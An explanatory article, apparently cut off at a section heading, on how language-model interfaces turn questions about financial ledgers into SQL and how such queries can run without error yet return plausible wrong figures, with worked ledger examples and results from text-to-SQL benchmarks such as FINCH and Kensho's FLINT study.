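# Confidently wrong answers from natural-language interfaces to financial records

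## What is a natural-language interface to financial records, and how does it produce an answer?

A natural-language interface to financial records is software that takes a question in ordinary words, such as "What was our revenue in the first quarter?", turns it into a database query, runs the query and reports the result. Until recently, a manager who wanted a figure that wasn't in a standard report had to ask someone who knew SQL, the standard language for querying relational databases. Large language models, programs trained on large amounts of text, can now write the SQL instead. Makers of accounting software and data warehouses have built these models into their products, mostly for staff who don't know SQL.

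The number of people who use such interfaces is hard to estimate. The accounting software company Xero (2026) told a committee of the US House of Representatives that more than 2.6 million of its customers used AI features in the year to March 2026. That count covers AI features of every kind, so it is at best an upper limit on the number of Xero customers who used an interface to ask questions about their financial records.

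### How a company records its sales

Companies keep their books by double entry. Each transaction affects at least two accounts, with a debit to one and an equal credit to another, so total debits always match total credits. When a company sells goods for 500 on credit, the bookkeeper debits 500 to receivables (money that customers owe) and credits 500 to sales. If the customer returns the goods, the company issues a credit note and reverses both entries.

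An account here is a category, not a bank account. Each business draws up its own list of accounts, called the chart of accounts. *BookSQL* (Kumar, Dibbu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a restaurant with categories for advertising and licence fees, and a real-estate broker with categories for commissions and office supplies. The general ledger, or ledger, is the record of all transactions by account, and accountants build the financial statements from it.

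Only posted entries count towards those statements. A new entry is often a draft, which staff can change or delete until someone posts it. Software commonly keeps drafts and posted entries in the same tables, with a status code to tell them apart. Each posted entry belongs to an accounting period, usually a month, which the company closes once it has checked the figures. Periods follow the fiscal year, which need not start in January, so "the first quarter" may mean April to June. Companies in the same group also sell to one another. These intercompany sales appear in the seller's ledger, but accountants remove them from the group's combined accounts because they bring in no revenue from outside the group.

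A small invented ledger brings these distinctions together. It holds the following entries for one company's fiscal first quarter:

| Entries | Amount | Effect on net external revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Posted sales to outside customers | 1,000,000 | Added |
| Posted credit notes to those customers | 60,000 | Subtracted |
| Posted intercompany sales | 150,000 | None |
| Draft sales entries | 40,000 | None |

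Net external revenue, meaning what the company earned from outside customers after credit notes, is therefore 940,000.

### From the ledger to a query

Some interfaces query the accounting system directly. Others query a reporting database, often called a data warehouse, into which a scheduled job copies the ledger along with data on orders, stock or staff. Oracle offers both routes for its NetSuite accounting software. Its *Get Started with the NetSuite AI Connector Service for NetSuite Analytics Warehouse* describes how an outside language model can analyse NetSuite data in a separate cloud warehouse. A warehouse copy lacks any changes made since its last load, and the job that makes it may rename columns or merge tables.

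A relational database stores data in tables of rows and columns. After examining the databases of several businesses and consulting finance experts, Kumar and colleagues chose seven tables as typical of accounting: a large table of transactions, and smaller ones for customers, vendors, employees, products and services, payment methods and the chart of accounts. The tables are linked by keys, which are columns whose values identify rows. For example, a row in the transactions table can contain the account number 4000, while the chart of accounts contains that account's name and type. The schema is the description of all the tables, columns and links.

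For the example ledger, a correct query might read as follows.

```
SELECT SUM(l.credit - l.debit)
FROM ledger_lines AS l
JOIN accounts AS a ON a.account_id = l.account_id
WHERE a.account_type = 'Revenue'
  AND l.status = 2
  AND l.intercompany = 0
  AND l.fiscal_quarter = '2026-Q1';
```

The JOIN line matches each ledger line to its account using the key they share. The conditions after WHERE keep only lines that belong to revenue accounts, are posted (status 2 in this database), record sales to outsiders, and fall in the right quarter. The first line adds up the credits and subtracts the debits. Sales are credits and credit notes are debits, so the result is 1,000,000 less 60,000, or 940,000. A newcomer could not tell from the word "revenue" that status 2 means posted, or that the intercompany column exists.

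### One question, step by step

Suppose a sales director types "What was our revenue in the first quarter?" and means net external revenue. Products differ in the details, but they generally answer the question in the steps below.

| Step | In the example | What performs it |
|---|---|---|
| Interpret the question | "Revenue" means net external revenue; "first quarter" means the fiscal one | Language model |
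| Choose tables and columns | Ledger lines joined to accounts | Language model, often with a search program that narrows the choice |
| Resolve names to stored codes | "Posted" becomes status 2 | Database lookup, then language model |
| Write the query | The SQL above | Language model |
| Run the query | 940,000 | Database engine |
| Put the result into words | "Revenue in Q1 was 940,000" | Language model or fixed template |

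The model's interpretation of a question depends heavily on the other material it receives. According to Databricks' *Genie Agents concepts*, the documentation for a data-warehouse product, this material includes table and column descriptions, sample values, example queries, the earlier conversation and plain-text instructions from the company's own experts. Some companies also maintain a semantic layer, a set of definitions linking terms such as "revenue" to the data in the database. If the meaning is still unclear, the system can ask the user a follow-up question, or the model can choose an interpretation without asking.

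Researchers use the term "schema linking" for choosing tables and columns, and "value linking" for matching words to stored values (*DIVER*, 2026). In financial databases, value linking can be the harder of the two. *From Benchmarks to Production* (Sehanobish, Coelho and colleagues, 2026) describes FLINT, a system that Kensho Technologies runs over a commercial database of company financials and deals. That database identifies Nvidia by the number 32307, total revenue by 28 and annual figures by 1. The schema shows only that these columns hold integers, so a model that sees the schema alone cannot work out which integer it needs.

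FLINT therefore looks up the codes before it writes a query. For a question about a financial metric, it narrows a table of 11,412 metrics to about 2,500 that experts have marked as commonly used, then uses approximate text matching to find 50 to 100 candidates, from which a language model makes the final choice. A separate service converts company names to numeric codes, because the database covers more than 20 million entities and plain text matching is unreliable at that scale. In parallel, the system retrieves the three most similar questions from a small set of expert-written examples, to show the model how queries of that type should join the tables. The query for "Nvidia revenue from 2020 to 2025" has six joins. The same sort of question about Alibaba, which reports in Chinese yuan, needs ten because it also requires currency conversion.

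The database engine then runs the SQL. This step is deterministic, so the same query on the same data gives the same result, and the arithmetic is reliable. The steps that rely on a language model are not guaranteed to be consistent. Databricks warns in *Use a Genie space to explore business data*, a user guide written under the product's earlier name, that the same question may produce different outputs when submitted several times. A correctly calculated sum can therefore depend on filters that the model might not choose if asked again.

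### Single queries, agents and documents

The simplest interfaces write one query per question. According to Snowflake's documentation, Cortex Analyst, a tool for its data warehouse, can answer only questions that SQL can resolve, not broader ones such as "What trends do you observe?" The tool can follow a conversation, but it has no access to the results of its earlier queries. If a user asks for a list of products and then for the revenue of "the second product," it cannot look up which product that is.

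An agent is a language model that works in several steps, calling tools such as a database and reacting to what they return. Databricks offers a Chat mode, which answers with a single SQL query, and an Agent mode, which makes a plan, runs several queries, revises the plan based on the results and writes a report. Agent mode suits questions about why a figure changed, but its broader task leaves more room for error. For example, an agent can report the correct revenue figure but give the wrong reason for a fall in revenue. *Evaluating Enterprise Analytics Agents* (2026) lists the interpretation of results among the things a reviewer has to check, including whether the agent has made causal claims that the data do not support.

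Querying records also differs from reading documents. When a model answers from a PDF of an annual report, it finds the figure in the text and may not need a query. When it answers from a ledger, the database computes the figure from many rows, and the user often has no document in which to look it up. Databricks' Chat mode uses only structured tables, but its Agent mode can also use files, so one answer may draw on both.

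### Current products and what their makers say about accuracy

Sage Intacct, an accounting product, has a Finance Intelligence Agent that takes questions such as "What were the 3 largest bills paid last month?" Sage's guide, *About the Finance Intelligence Agent*, describes a tab that lists the steps behind each answer, and tells users to always "verify the totals and calculations". The tool does not change records, and according to *Finance Intelligence Agent FAQs* it may return nothing when a question has several steps or combines data across applications. Although the tool is meant to let people ask in their own words, Sage recommends the ready-made questions in its *Finance Intelligence Agent Prompt Library* for the most reliable results, because their wording matches the way the tool retrieves and calculates data.

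NetSuite instead lets customers connect an outside assistant, such as Claude or ChatGPT, to their accounts. The assistant can run existing reports and saved searches, or write read-only queries in SuiteQL, NetSuite's query language. Oracle's *NetSuite AI Connector Service FAQ* says that using reports and saved searches improves accuracy, but that the assistant may still produce incorrect or "hallucinated" results, and it advises users always to check them against NetSuite data. According to the FAQ, the connector's report tools can filter by date and subsidiary but not by accounting period, so a person or the model has to convert a fiscal quarter into dates.

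Databricks' Genie is a general tool for company data, not an accounting product. It can show the source tables, filters and result table with an answer, and the SQL on request. In the user guide, Databricks still warns of "hallucinations or errors" and asks users to check the responses. In its statement on trust and safety, the company reports extensive testing of its AI features but gives no error rate. Snowflake, in its documentation, calls the SQL from Cortex Analyst "highly accurate" but gives no accuracy figure.

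Intuit introduces the assistant in its QuickBooks software without advising users to check its answers. It uses the slogan "Ask once, know instantly, act confidently" and offers "Can I afford payroll next week?" as a sample question. Other makers do advise users to check, but this is hard for the people these products are for. A user who cannot read SQL has to find or build the report that the interface was supposed to replace.

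### Silent errors

An interface can fail in a way that makes it clear to the user that there is no figure yet. For example, the model may write a query with a misspelt column name, which the database rejects with an error message, or the system may reply that it cannot answer.

A silent error is a wrong answer from a query that ran successfully and gave no warning. If the model leaves the intercompany filter out of the query above, the database adds up the selected rows correctly but returns 1,090,000 instead of 940,000. The reply, "Revenue in Q1 was 1,090,000", has the same form as a correct one, so the sales director has no particular reason to doubt a figure that is about 16% too high. *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics* (2026) calls this failure "silent hallucination" and considers it arguably more dangerous than a visible error, because the misinformation reaches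 business decisions without any signal. *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* (2026) similarly treats a query that returns a plausible wrong number as far more harmful than one that does not run.

The two failures are also detected differently. *TAHOE* (Chen, Song and Li, 2026), a paper from the technology company ByteDance, points out that the database catches invalid SQL, whereas finding a query that runs but returns the wrong data requires a known correct answer or a human check. A sales director asking a new question usually has no known answer to compare against and no one to check the result.

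Software can act on an error message. FLINT sends a failed query back to the model with the message and lets it try once more, but a query that runs goes straight to the user. Such retries remove visible failures but leave most wrong answers from queries that run. The results that Chen and colleagues report for their own system, which gives the model short hints drawn from earlier mistakes, fit this pattern. On the 113 test questions from which the system had learned its hints, the database accepted every query, but only 79% of the queries returned the right result. The gap can be much wider in finance. Sehanobish and colleagues tested seven existing systems on Kensho's data and found that at least 99% of the queries ran, but no system answered even half of the questions correctly.

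The mistake isn't always obvious, even to someone who can read the SQL. Kumar and colleagues print a sample query for a customer's largest sale "in the last month". It selects rows whose month number is one less than the current month's, but sets no condition on the year. In June it would search May of every year on file, and in January it would search for month zero and find nothing.

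## How can a query run without an error message and return the wrong figure?

A database engine checks the grammar of the SQL, looks up each table and column name in the schema, and then computes the result. An error message means that one of these steps failed. The engine doesn't receive the user's question, so it cannot check whether the query answers that question. A query that lacks a necessary filter passes all three steps and returns the wrong figure without an error message.

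Even the check on names can miss columns that don't exist. Shen, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding, Detecting, and Repairing Real-World In-Context-Learning-Based Text-to-SQL Errors*, describe queries with invented column names that ran anyway in SQLite, a widely used database engine. In one, the invented column was in a subquery (a query nested inside another). SQLite found a column of that name in the outer query and used it, which made the condition true for every row. SQLite also handles data types in ways users may not expect. When a query divided one whole number by another, SQLite returned 1, although the correct ratio was 1.416. When a column stored speeds as text, SQLite ranked 91.610 above 257.320 because the character 9 comes after 2. A question about a profit margin or the largest invoice could run into the same problems.

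### One question, five figures

In the example ledger, net external revenue for the first quarter is 940,000, and we assume it was 960,000 in the previous quarter. Each wrong query below differs from the correct one in only one way, and the database runs them all without an error message.

| Query | Result | Error | Apparent change from previous quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct query | 940,000 | None | −2.1% |
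| Includes drafts | 980,000 | +4.3% | +2.1% |
| Ignores credit notes | 1,000,000 | +6.4% | +4.2% |
| Includes intercompany sales | 1,090,000 | +16.0% | +13.5% |
| Counts one 200,000 invoice three times | 1,340,000 | +42.6% | +39.6% |

All five figures are plausible for a company of this size. Revenue fell slightly, but every wrong figure shows growth. Even 1,340,000 could pass for a very good quarter, especially in a seasonal business. Errors can also combine. A query that ignores credit notes and includes drafts returns 1,040,000.

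### Wrong codes and missing filters

Drafts in the example ledger have status 1, but a model that doesn't know the codes may guess that 1 means posted:

```
AND l.status = 1
```

The query then returns 40,000, the total of the drafts. A sales director would probably notice that, but other wrong codes are harder to spot. In the database behind Kensho's FLINT system, period type 1 means annual and 2 means quarterly, so one wrong digit can replace a quarter's figure with a year's. The same database splits the financial sector into five industry codes, so a filter that lists only four leaves out part of the sector without an error message. In the other systems Sehanobish and colleagues tested, wrong codes appeared in 64% to 96% of failures.

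A filter can also be missing altogether. The conditions below select the right accounts and the right quarter, but say nothing about drafts or intercompany sales:

```
WHERE a.account_type = 'Revenue'
  AND l.fiscal_quarter = '2026-Q1'
```

The result is 1,130,000. The user's question didn't mention drafts or intercompany sales either, so writing the correct query required knowledge of the company's conventions. Sehanobish and colleagues give similar examples from their own data. For example, a query for a company's market capitalisation needs a filter for its primary stock-market listing, which few users would think to ask for.

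### Rows duplicated or lost in a join

If a join matches one ledger line to three rows in another table, the result contains that line three times, and a sum counts every copy. Suppose the model adds a table of shipments to the correct query, perhaps to look up where the goods went:

```
SELECT SUM(l.credit - l.debit)
FROM ledger_lines AS l
LEFT JOIN shipments AS s ON s.invoice_id = l.invoice_id
```

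The other join and the filters stay the same. The company delivered the goods on one 200,000 invoice in three shipments, so the query counts the invoice three times and overstates revenue by 400,000. The rest of the total is right because LEFT JOIN keeps ledger lines that have no shipment, and no other line matches more than one shipment. An ordinary JOIN would also drop the credit notes, which have no shipments.

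A join may also match the wrong columns. *SQLENS* (Gong, Lei and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a bank's database. The question was how many of the clients who opened accounts at the Jesenik branch were women. The generated query looked for "Female" where the database stores "F", and spelt the branch name without its capital letter, so it returned 0 instead of 26. With both values corrected, it would still have matched client numbers to account numbers and so returned 23, which a user would have little reason to question.

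### Wrong periods and confused balances

Suppose the company's fiscal year starts in April. A model that assumes a calendar year writes:

```
AND l.posting_date >= '2026-01-01'
AND l.posting_date <  '2026-04-01'
```

This returns 960,000, the correct revenue for the previous quarter. The user might recognise the number from an earlier report and find it reassuring.

Another mistake is to confuse a movement with a balance. Revenue is a movement, which builds up over a period. Receivables are a balance, measured on a given date. Some databases keep a table of month-end balances, and a model may add them up as if they were sales:

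```
SELECT SUM(b.balance)
FROM month_end_balances AS b
WHERE b.account_id = 1100
  AND b.fiscal_quarter = '2026-Q1';
```

Suppose customers owed 300,000, 320,000 and 310,000 at the three month-ends of a quarter. A query that adds these balances returns 930,000, but customers owed 310,000 at the end of the quarter. *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics* gives the same warning about inventory, for which a query should use the latest daily count instead of adding the daily counts together. A query that adds up only the quarter's entries in the receivables account is also wrong, because it returns the change in what customers owe instead of the amount.

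### Signs and currencies

Instead of separate columns for debits and credits, many systems use a single amount column in which credits are negative. Sales then appear as −1,000,000 and credit notes as 60,000, and a query has to reverse the sign of the total. A model may instead remove the minus sign from each line, which turns the credit notes into extra sales:

```
SELECT -SUM(l.amount)       -- correct: 940,000
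SELECT SUM(ABS(l.amount))   -- wrong: 1,060,000
```

Currencies cause a similar problem when a ledger stores each amount twice, once in the currency of the invoice and once in the company's own. A model that picks the wrong column adds dollars to euros:

```
SELECT SUM(l.amount_invoice_currency)
```

For sales of 600,000 dollars and 400,000 euros, this returns 1,000,000. If a euro is worth 1.10 dollars, the correct total is 1,040,000 dollars.

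A query's result also depends on which exchange rate it uses. The reference query that Sehanobish and colleagues print for Alibaba's 2024 revenue converts yuan to dollars at the rate on the last day of the reporting period. Accountants normally use that rate for balances, but translate revenue at the rate on the date of each sale or at an average rate for the period. A query using either method would run without an error message, but the figures would differ.

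### Retired columns and wrong definitions

Old columns often remain in a database after the company has stopped using them. Suppose the company replaced a column called `ic_flag` with `intercompany` in 2024, and the old column has contained 0 in every row since then. A model may still choose it:

```
AND l.ic_flag = 0
```

The filter removes nothing, so the query returns 1,090,000. A reviewer reading the SQL would see what looks like an intercompany filter. Tables with similar names can cause the same confusion. Gong and colleagues describe a database with tables called "dept" and "department", and note that such near-duplicates can arise when a company merges data or keeps several versions of it.

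Sometimes the column is current but measures something else. A model could take revenue from the orders table:

```
SELECT SUM(o.order_total)
FROM orders AS o
WHERE o.fiscal_quarter = '2026-Q1';
```

A query can run without an error and return the value of all orders placed, including any that customers later cancelled. Gong and colleagues give the example of "What were the total sales last quarter?" asked of a table with both gross and net sales columns. Either column can be right, and the schema alone is not enough to determine which one the user means. If the model picks one without asking, it may pick the other the next time.

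### Questions the data cannot answer

A user might ask how much of the first quarter's revenue came from an advertising campaign that began in March. The ledger doesn't record which customers saw the campaign, but the model can write a query with the nearest column it finds:

```
JOIN customers AS c ON c.customer_id = l.customer_id
WHERE c.first_order_date >= '2026-03-01'
```

The result is revenue from customers who first ordered after the campaign began, whether or not they had seen it. The interface should have reported that the question could not be answered from the data.

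A correct SQL query can return the wrong figure if the data is incomplete. If a data warehouse hasn't yet loaded June's entries, a query for April-to-June revenue returns the total for April and May, and nothing in the result shows that June is missing.

### When the written answer contradicts the query

A language model can also make a mistake when it puts the result into words. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) describes a query that returns region A while the reply names region B, and an explanation that describes trial accounts as excluded when the query included them. In the ledger example, the correct query might return 940,000 and the reply might be "Revenue grew to 940,000 in Q1", even though the query did not fetch the previous quarter's figure and revenue had fallen.

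Dutta and Moharir also tested how well descriptions match queries, using a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and 100 benchmark questions. In one condition, the model summarised in words what it was going to compute, then wrote the SQL. The database ran 83 of the queries, but only 67 answers were consistent with both the query and the summary, so for at least 16 questions the query ran but something in the wording or the result did not match. A plain-language explanation therefore does not prove what the database computed.

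Fluent wording can also make a wrong figure look more reliable. The reply "Revenue in Q1 was 1,090,000" repeats the terms "revenue" and "Q1" from the user's question, but the figure is only the sum of the rows that the query selected. A user who sees their own terms beside an exact number can easily assume that the query used their definitions.

### What the published error counts measure

Shen and colleagues examined 4,602 queries that were marked wrong on two general benchmarks, BIRD and Spider. The queries came from four systems built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, both now old models. The published paper sorts the errors into 27 types in seven categories, while an earlier version, which other papers still cite, had 29 types. The researchers left 1,905 queries out of their error statistics because they considered the benchmark's marking unreliable. The reference query itself was wrong in just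 over half of those cases.

The shares below are calculated from the paper's counts. They are shares of 3,655 error labels, not of queries, because one query can contain several errors.

| Category | Example | Share of labels |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax and schema | A function or column that doesn't exist | 10.6% |
| Logic | Division that drops the decimals | 2.1% |
| Convention | A filter for a value that the column never contains | 13.3% |
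| Semantic | The wrong table, column or condition for the question | 30.9% |
| Unclassifiable or rare | A query that needs a complete rewrite | 43.1% |

Only the errors in the top row normally produce an error message. The share of semantic errors probably understates how often models misunderstood the question, because the researchers could not trace the errors in queries that needed a rewrite. About 40% of the semantic errors were in the output columns, often a wrong numerator or denominator in a ratio.

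In this study, schema errors made up 81.2% of the errors that stopped queries from running. That figure does not include silent errors. *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics* cites it as evidence that schema-linking and business-logic errors cause over 80% of execution failures, but the figure covers only schema errors.

Better models make fewer mistakes overall, but a larger share of the remaining ones may produce no error message. *SQLBench* (2024) reported that stronger models were less likely to write SQL that failed and more likely to return wrong results. Shen and colleagues found that moving from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o cut errors by 42.7%, but one type rose from 15 cases to 22 on BIRD in a system called MAC-SQL. In these queries the model used "=" where it needed "IN", so SQLite compared a column with only the first of several values. In a ledger with several revenue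 accounts, that mistake could leave all but one out of the total.

*NL2SQL-BUGs* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) provides the other main taxonomy, as part of a benchmark that tests whether a model can detect a wrong query. It has 2,018 annotated examples, 999 of them wrong, and sorts the errors into nine categories and 31 subcategories. Six models classified the examples with an average accuracy of 75.16%, and the best two reached 76.81%. Guessing would score about 50%. GPT-4o, one of the best two, flagged 85% of the wrong queries but also almost a third of the correct ones.

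The models had particular trouble with conditions that the question only implied. When a query left out a condition that the question stated, the models named that type of error in 36% to 71% of cases. When the missing condition was implied, the figure was 0% to 14%, although the benchmark has few such cases. The filters for drafts and intercompany sales are both implied conditions.

These models are also old, but newer results suggest that the problem remains. In *Why, Where, How*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) studied 549 wrong queries from the same benchmark. Of the queries' 1,160 error labels, 29.3% were for columns, 21.3% for tables and joins, 14.3% for conditions and 11.4% for stored values. Four in five queries had more than one error, so fixing the most obvious one would often leave the answer wrong. When asked to correct the 110 queries with only one error, without being told what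 it was, Claude Opus 4.8 repaired 63.6% of them in one attempt.

None of these percentages can be assumed to hold for an accounting system. *A Survey of Text-to-SQL in the Era of LLMs* (2024) cautions that error taxonomies are often specific to particular datasets, and BIRD and Spider cover subjects such as schools, card games and medical tests. Sehanobish and colleagues provide a financial comparison in their analysis of FLINT's 117 errors, all from queries that ran. In 71 cases FLINT chose the right tables but the wrong columns, though some of these results only had a harmless extra or missing column. Another 30 had the right tables and columns but a wrong filter or calculation, and 16 used the wrong tables.

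### The same data in different tables

How a company arranges its tables also affects the answers. In *Same Data, Different Schemas*, Kanchinadam, Menachery and Deshpande (2026) stored the same invented social-media data under ten schemas. They asked four language models the same 15 questions under each schema and checked whether the results agreed. A model that fully understood the schemas would have given the same answers every time.

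Average agreement between pairs of schemas ranged from 33.85% for DeepSeek to 81.6% for Gemini. On a retail dataset, with clearer questions and some newer models, agreement ranged from 47.4% to 88.7%. Some of the disagreement came from queries that failed to run. Two results can also agree and both be wrong, so these figures don't measure accuracy.

Many of the mistakes occurred where one table held several kinds of record. In one schema, live streams shared a table with other live content, with a column for each row's type. Claude left out the filter on type when it counted the clips made from each stream, so the result had about 2,000 extra rows. It didn't need that filter in a schema with a separate structure for live streams.

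When accounting software keeps drafts and posted entries in one table, a model can write a query that runs without an error but counts drafts as revenue. If drafts had their own table, the model could leave them out of the query and still get revenue right. A company may therefore get different answers from its accounting system and its data warehouse if only one of them stores drafts separately, even when both hold the same entries.

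### Right answers by accident

A query can also return the correct figure without computing what the user asked for. Suppose an analyst takes the revenue query that has no filters for drafts or intercompany sales and tests it on the previous quarter, which the company has closed. That quarter has no drafts left and had no intercompany sales, so the missing filters make no difference to the total. The query returns 960,000, which matches the accounts, and the analyst saves it as an approved example. For the first quarter of 2026, the same query returns 1,130,000 instead of 940,000.

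Benchmarks have the same weakness when they compare a generated query with the reference query on a single database. *SpotIt* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a question asking how many male patients met certain conditions. One query counted each patient once, while the other counted a patient again for every matching examination, the same kind of double counting as in the shipments example. Both returned 2 on the benchmark's database, but they would differ if any patient had two such examinations.

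To find such cases, Klopfenstein and colleagues used software that searches for a small database on which the two queries give different results. With this check, the measured accuracy of ten systems on BIRD fell by between 11.3% and 14.2%. Some of the lost credit may have been deserved, because the faulty query was often the reference query. In the patient example, the researchers considered the question ambiguous and both readings defensible.

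Liu and colleagues count a query as wrong if it gives the right answer only on the current data. However, they labelled their examples mainly by comparing results on one database, so they may have labelled some accidentally right queries "correct". In Dutta and Moharir's 100-question test, roughly half of the correct answers came from queries that failed the researchers' checks. Such a query may stop giving the right answer when the data change or when a user asks a slightly different question.

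## How often are the answers wrong on financial database benchmarks?

A benchmark for these interfaces is a set of questions about a test database, each paired with a reference query that the benchmark's authors treat as correct. The interface being tested writes its own query for each question. Software then runs both queries and compares the results. Execution accuracy is the share of questions for which the results match.

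Published scores range from under 1% to over 96%. Much of that spread comes from differences between the benchmarks, so a score means little unless the reader knows what data the researchers used and how they marked the answers.

### How researchers compute execution accuracy

Klopfenstein and colleagues write out the rule that BIRD uses. In simplified form:

```
score = 1   if P(D) and Q(D) contain the same set of rows
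        0   otherwise
```

Here P is the generated query, Q is the reference query and D is the test database. Execution accuracy is the average score over all questions.

In the example ledger, the reference query returns 940,000, so a query that returns 1,090,000 scores 0. A query that fails with an error message also scores 0, although it would not mislead the sales director. Readers can separate the two cases if the researchers also report execution success, the share of queries that run. If 99% of queries run and 47% return the right result, 52% run but return a wrong result without warning.

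The rule can be too strict. A result of 939,999 scores 0, just as 1,340,000 does, and so does a correct figure with a harmless extra column. The rule can also be too lenient, because comparing sets ignores repeated rows and row order. A list of overdue invoices passes even if one invoice appears three times, and anyone who adds it up will get the wrong total. A ranking of the largest customers passes even if the customers are in the wrong order.

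Spider, a general benchmark from 2018, compared the model's query with a reference query, clause by clause. Sehanobish and colleagues point out that this method rejects a correct query if the model has structured it differently from the reference.

### The first financial benchmarks

Two financial benchmarks appeared in 2024. BookSQL, an accounting dataset by Kumar and colleagues, has 78,433 questions paired with queries on one database of seven tables. BULL, released with a system called FinSQL, has 4,966 questions on three databases that average 26 tables each. Training a model on financial data improved results on BULL by up to 36% in relative terms, but accuracy fell steeply on the larger schemas.

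In *FINCH*, Singh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2025) combined both datasets with the finance-related parts of Spider and BIRD. They first ran all 85,638 reference queries, and 9,913 failed. BookSQL accounted for 9,526 of the failures, mostly because its queries named columns that don't exist. The finished benchmark has 75,725 questions, which equals the original total minus the failures. It covers 33 databases and 292 tables, but about 91% of the questions come from BookSQL, so the overall score mostly reflects performance on one accounting database.

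Singh and colleagues gave six open-weight models the question and the schema, and asked for a single query. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B did best, with an execution accuracy of 27.8%. The other five scored between 0.2% and 7.5%, including a Snowflake model trained specifically to write SQL, which scored 2.3%. These scores are weak evidence about current commercial products, because the models were small or mid-sized by 2026 standards and could not inspect the data or correct a failed query. The researchers also do not report how many queries ran, so the share of queries that ran but returned wrong answers is unknown.

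The clause-by-clause results are more informative. GPT-OSS-120B matched the reference query's LIMIT clause, which sets the number of rows to return, in 73.8% of cases, but matched the WHERE clause, which contains the filters, in only 6.9%.

The paper also proposes a score of its own, to correct for the strictness of execution accuracy. With the settings that the researchers chose, it is:

```
FINCH Score = S × (0.3 + 0.7 × e)
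```

S measures how closely the clauses of the two queries match, on a scale from 0 to 1, with more weight on clauses that matter in finance. The value of e is 1 if the result is within a set tolerance of the reference result, and 0 otherwise. A tolerance of 0.01% would accept any figure within 94 of 940,000, which is sensible for most business purposes. The partial credit is harder to defend for users who cannot read SQL. A query that lacks only the intercompany filter might have an S of 0.9 and earn 0.27, but the sales director would still receive the wrong figure of 1,090,000. Singh and colleagues justify the credit by noting that analysts can often repair a nearly correct query.

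### Kensho's test on commercial financial data

The most detailed test on financial data comes from Sehanobish and colleagues at Kensho, who published it in October 2026. Domain experts prepared 359 questions from queries that Kensho had logged over six months, and wrote a reference query for each. The Financials dataset has 221 questions on 24 tables, about topics such as company revenue and share prices. The Transactions dataset has 138 questions on 18 tables, about acquisitions, share buybacks and other deals. The average query joins five to six tables, compared with 1.2 joins on Spider and 1.8 on BIRD.

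The researchers compared FLINT with seven published systems. All of them used the same language model, Claude Opus 4.5 from 2025, so the differences in their results come from the software and instructions around the model.

| System | Main method | Financials | Transactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLINT | Looks up codes; uses expert-written rules and examples | 68.8% | 65.2% |
| ReFoRCE | Explores the database, then revises its query | 46.6% | 47.1% |
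| FlexSQL | Plans, explores the schema, checks its answer | 43.4% | 40.6% |
| CHESS | Writes ten queries and selects one | 35.6% | 49.6% |
| DIN-SQL | Splits the task into smaller steps | 33.5% | 36.5% |
| MAC-SQL | Runs up to five trial queries | 33.3% | 37.3% |
| DAIL-SQL | Adds similar solved examples | 31.7% | 39.9% |
| Chase-SQL | Writes several queries and compares them in pairs | 16.3% | 21.0% |
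| Claude with three examples | Single prompt | 38.0% | 42.8% |
| Claude without examples | Single prompt | 12.7% | 15.9% |

At least 99% of each system's queries ran, so about half or more of the answers from the seven existing systems were silent errors. Claude with three solved examples in its prompt did better than five of the seven systems on both datasets, which suggests that elaborate software adds little without knowledge of the particular database.

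The researchers scored answers in two steps, so these percentages differ from plain execution accuracy. They first compared the structure of the queries and the values in the results, which settled about 60% of cases. A language model judged the rest, and the researchers agreed with 47 of the 50 decisions they checked by hand. The model's errors might move a score by three or four points, much less than FLINT's lead over the best existing system, which was 22 points on Financials and almost 16 on Transactions.

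FLINT's accuracy rises to about 85% on Financials and 76% on Transactions if answers with a harmless extra or missing column count as correct. That still leaves about one wrong answer in seven on Financials and one in four on Transactions. Comparing these accuracy figures with ReFoRCE's 46.6% would be unfair, because the researchers made this adjustment only for their own system, FLINT.

FLINT answered 64% of the simplest Financials questions correctly, fewer than the 75% it got right at moderate complexity but more than the 54% it got right among the most complex. About half of the failures on simple questions were harmless column differences. In others, FLINT picked the wrong company or made the query too complicated, for example by adding an unnecessary currency conversion.

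Kensho sells a data-retrieval service that uses FLINT, so it has an interest in the result. Its staff selected the questions, and its experts wrote both the reference queries and the rules and examples that FLINT receives. They also adapted the rival systems, in one case leaving out a step that looks up stored values, but they gave three rivals parts of FLINT's software, without which those systems could not have identified companies. The data are private, so outside researchers cannot repeat the test.

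The conventions built into the reference queries matter more than any of these choices. In Kensho's data, "revenue" means annual revenue unless the question says otherwise, and "stock price" means the closing price. FLINT's instructions spell out such conventions, while its rivals had to guess or infer them from examples, so part of FLINT's lead comes from having been given the conventions. That weakens the case for FLINT's engineering, but it makes the test more relevant to a company buying a general product, which will also lack that company's conventions.

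### How much of the error comes from numeric codes?

Kensho's database contains unexplained numeric codes. To measure their effect, Sehanobish and colleagues checked whether each generated query contained all the codes in the reference query. On Financials, FLINT's queries did so 94% of the time, compared with 6% to 46% for the existing systems.

Across the seven existing systems, 64% to 96% of failures on Financials had at least one wrong code. The paper's introduction gives this range as 76% to 96%, which matches the results if CHESS, the system with the lowest share, is excluded. On Transactions, the range is 46% to 94%.

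These shares probably overstate the problem. A query can join the table of metrics and filter on the name "Total Revenue" instead of its code, 28. It would return the right figure, but the check would count the code as missing. This seems to have happened often. When the researchers removed FLINT's lookup step, only 10% of its Financials queries passed the check on codes, yet 54.8% of its answers were correct. A failed query that the check marked as having a wrong code may therefore have failed for another reason.

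The same experiment gives better evidence that codes matter. When the researchers replaced the lookup step with a fixed list of common codes, which covered about 78% of the questions, accuracy fell by 14 points on Financials and by almost 32 points on Transactions. The list was not enough, because the model still had to choose between similar entries, such as total revenue and net revenue.

Wrong codes also defeat two common ways of improving a query. ReFoRCE revises its query in response to error messages, but a wrong code produces none. CHESS writes ten candidate queries, which doesn't help if all ten contain the same wrong code.

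### Why scores on general benchmarks are higher

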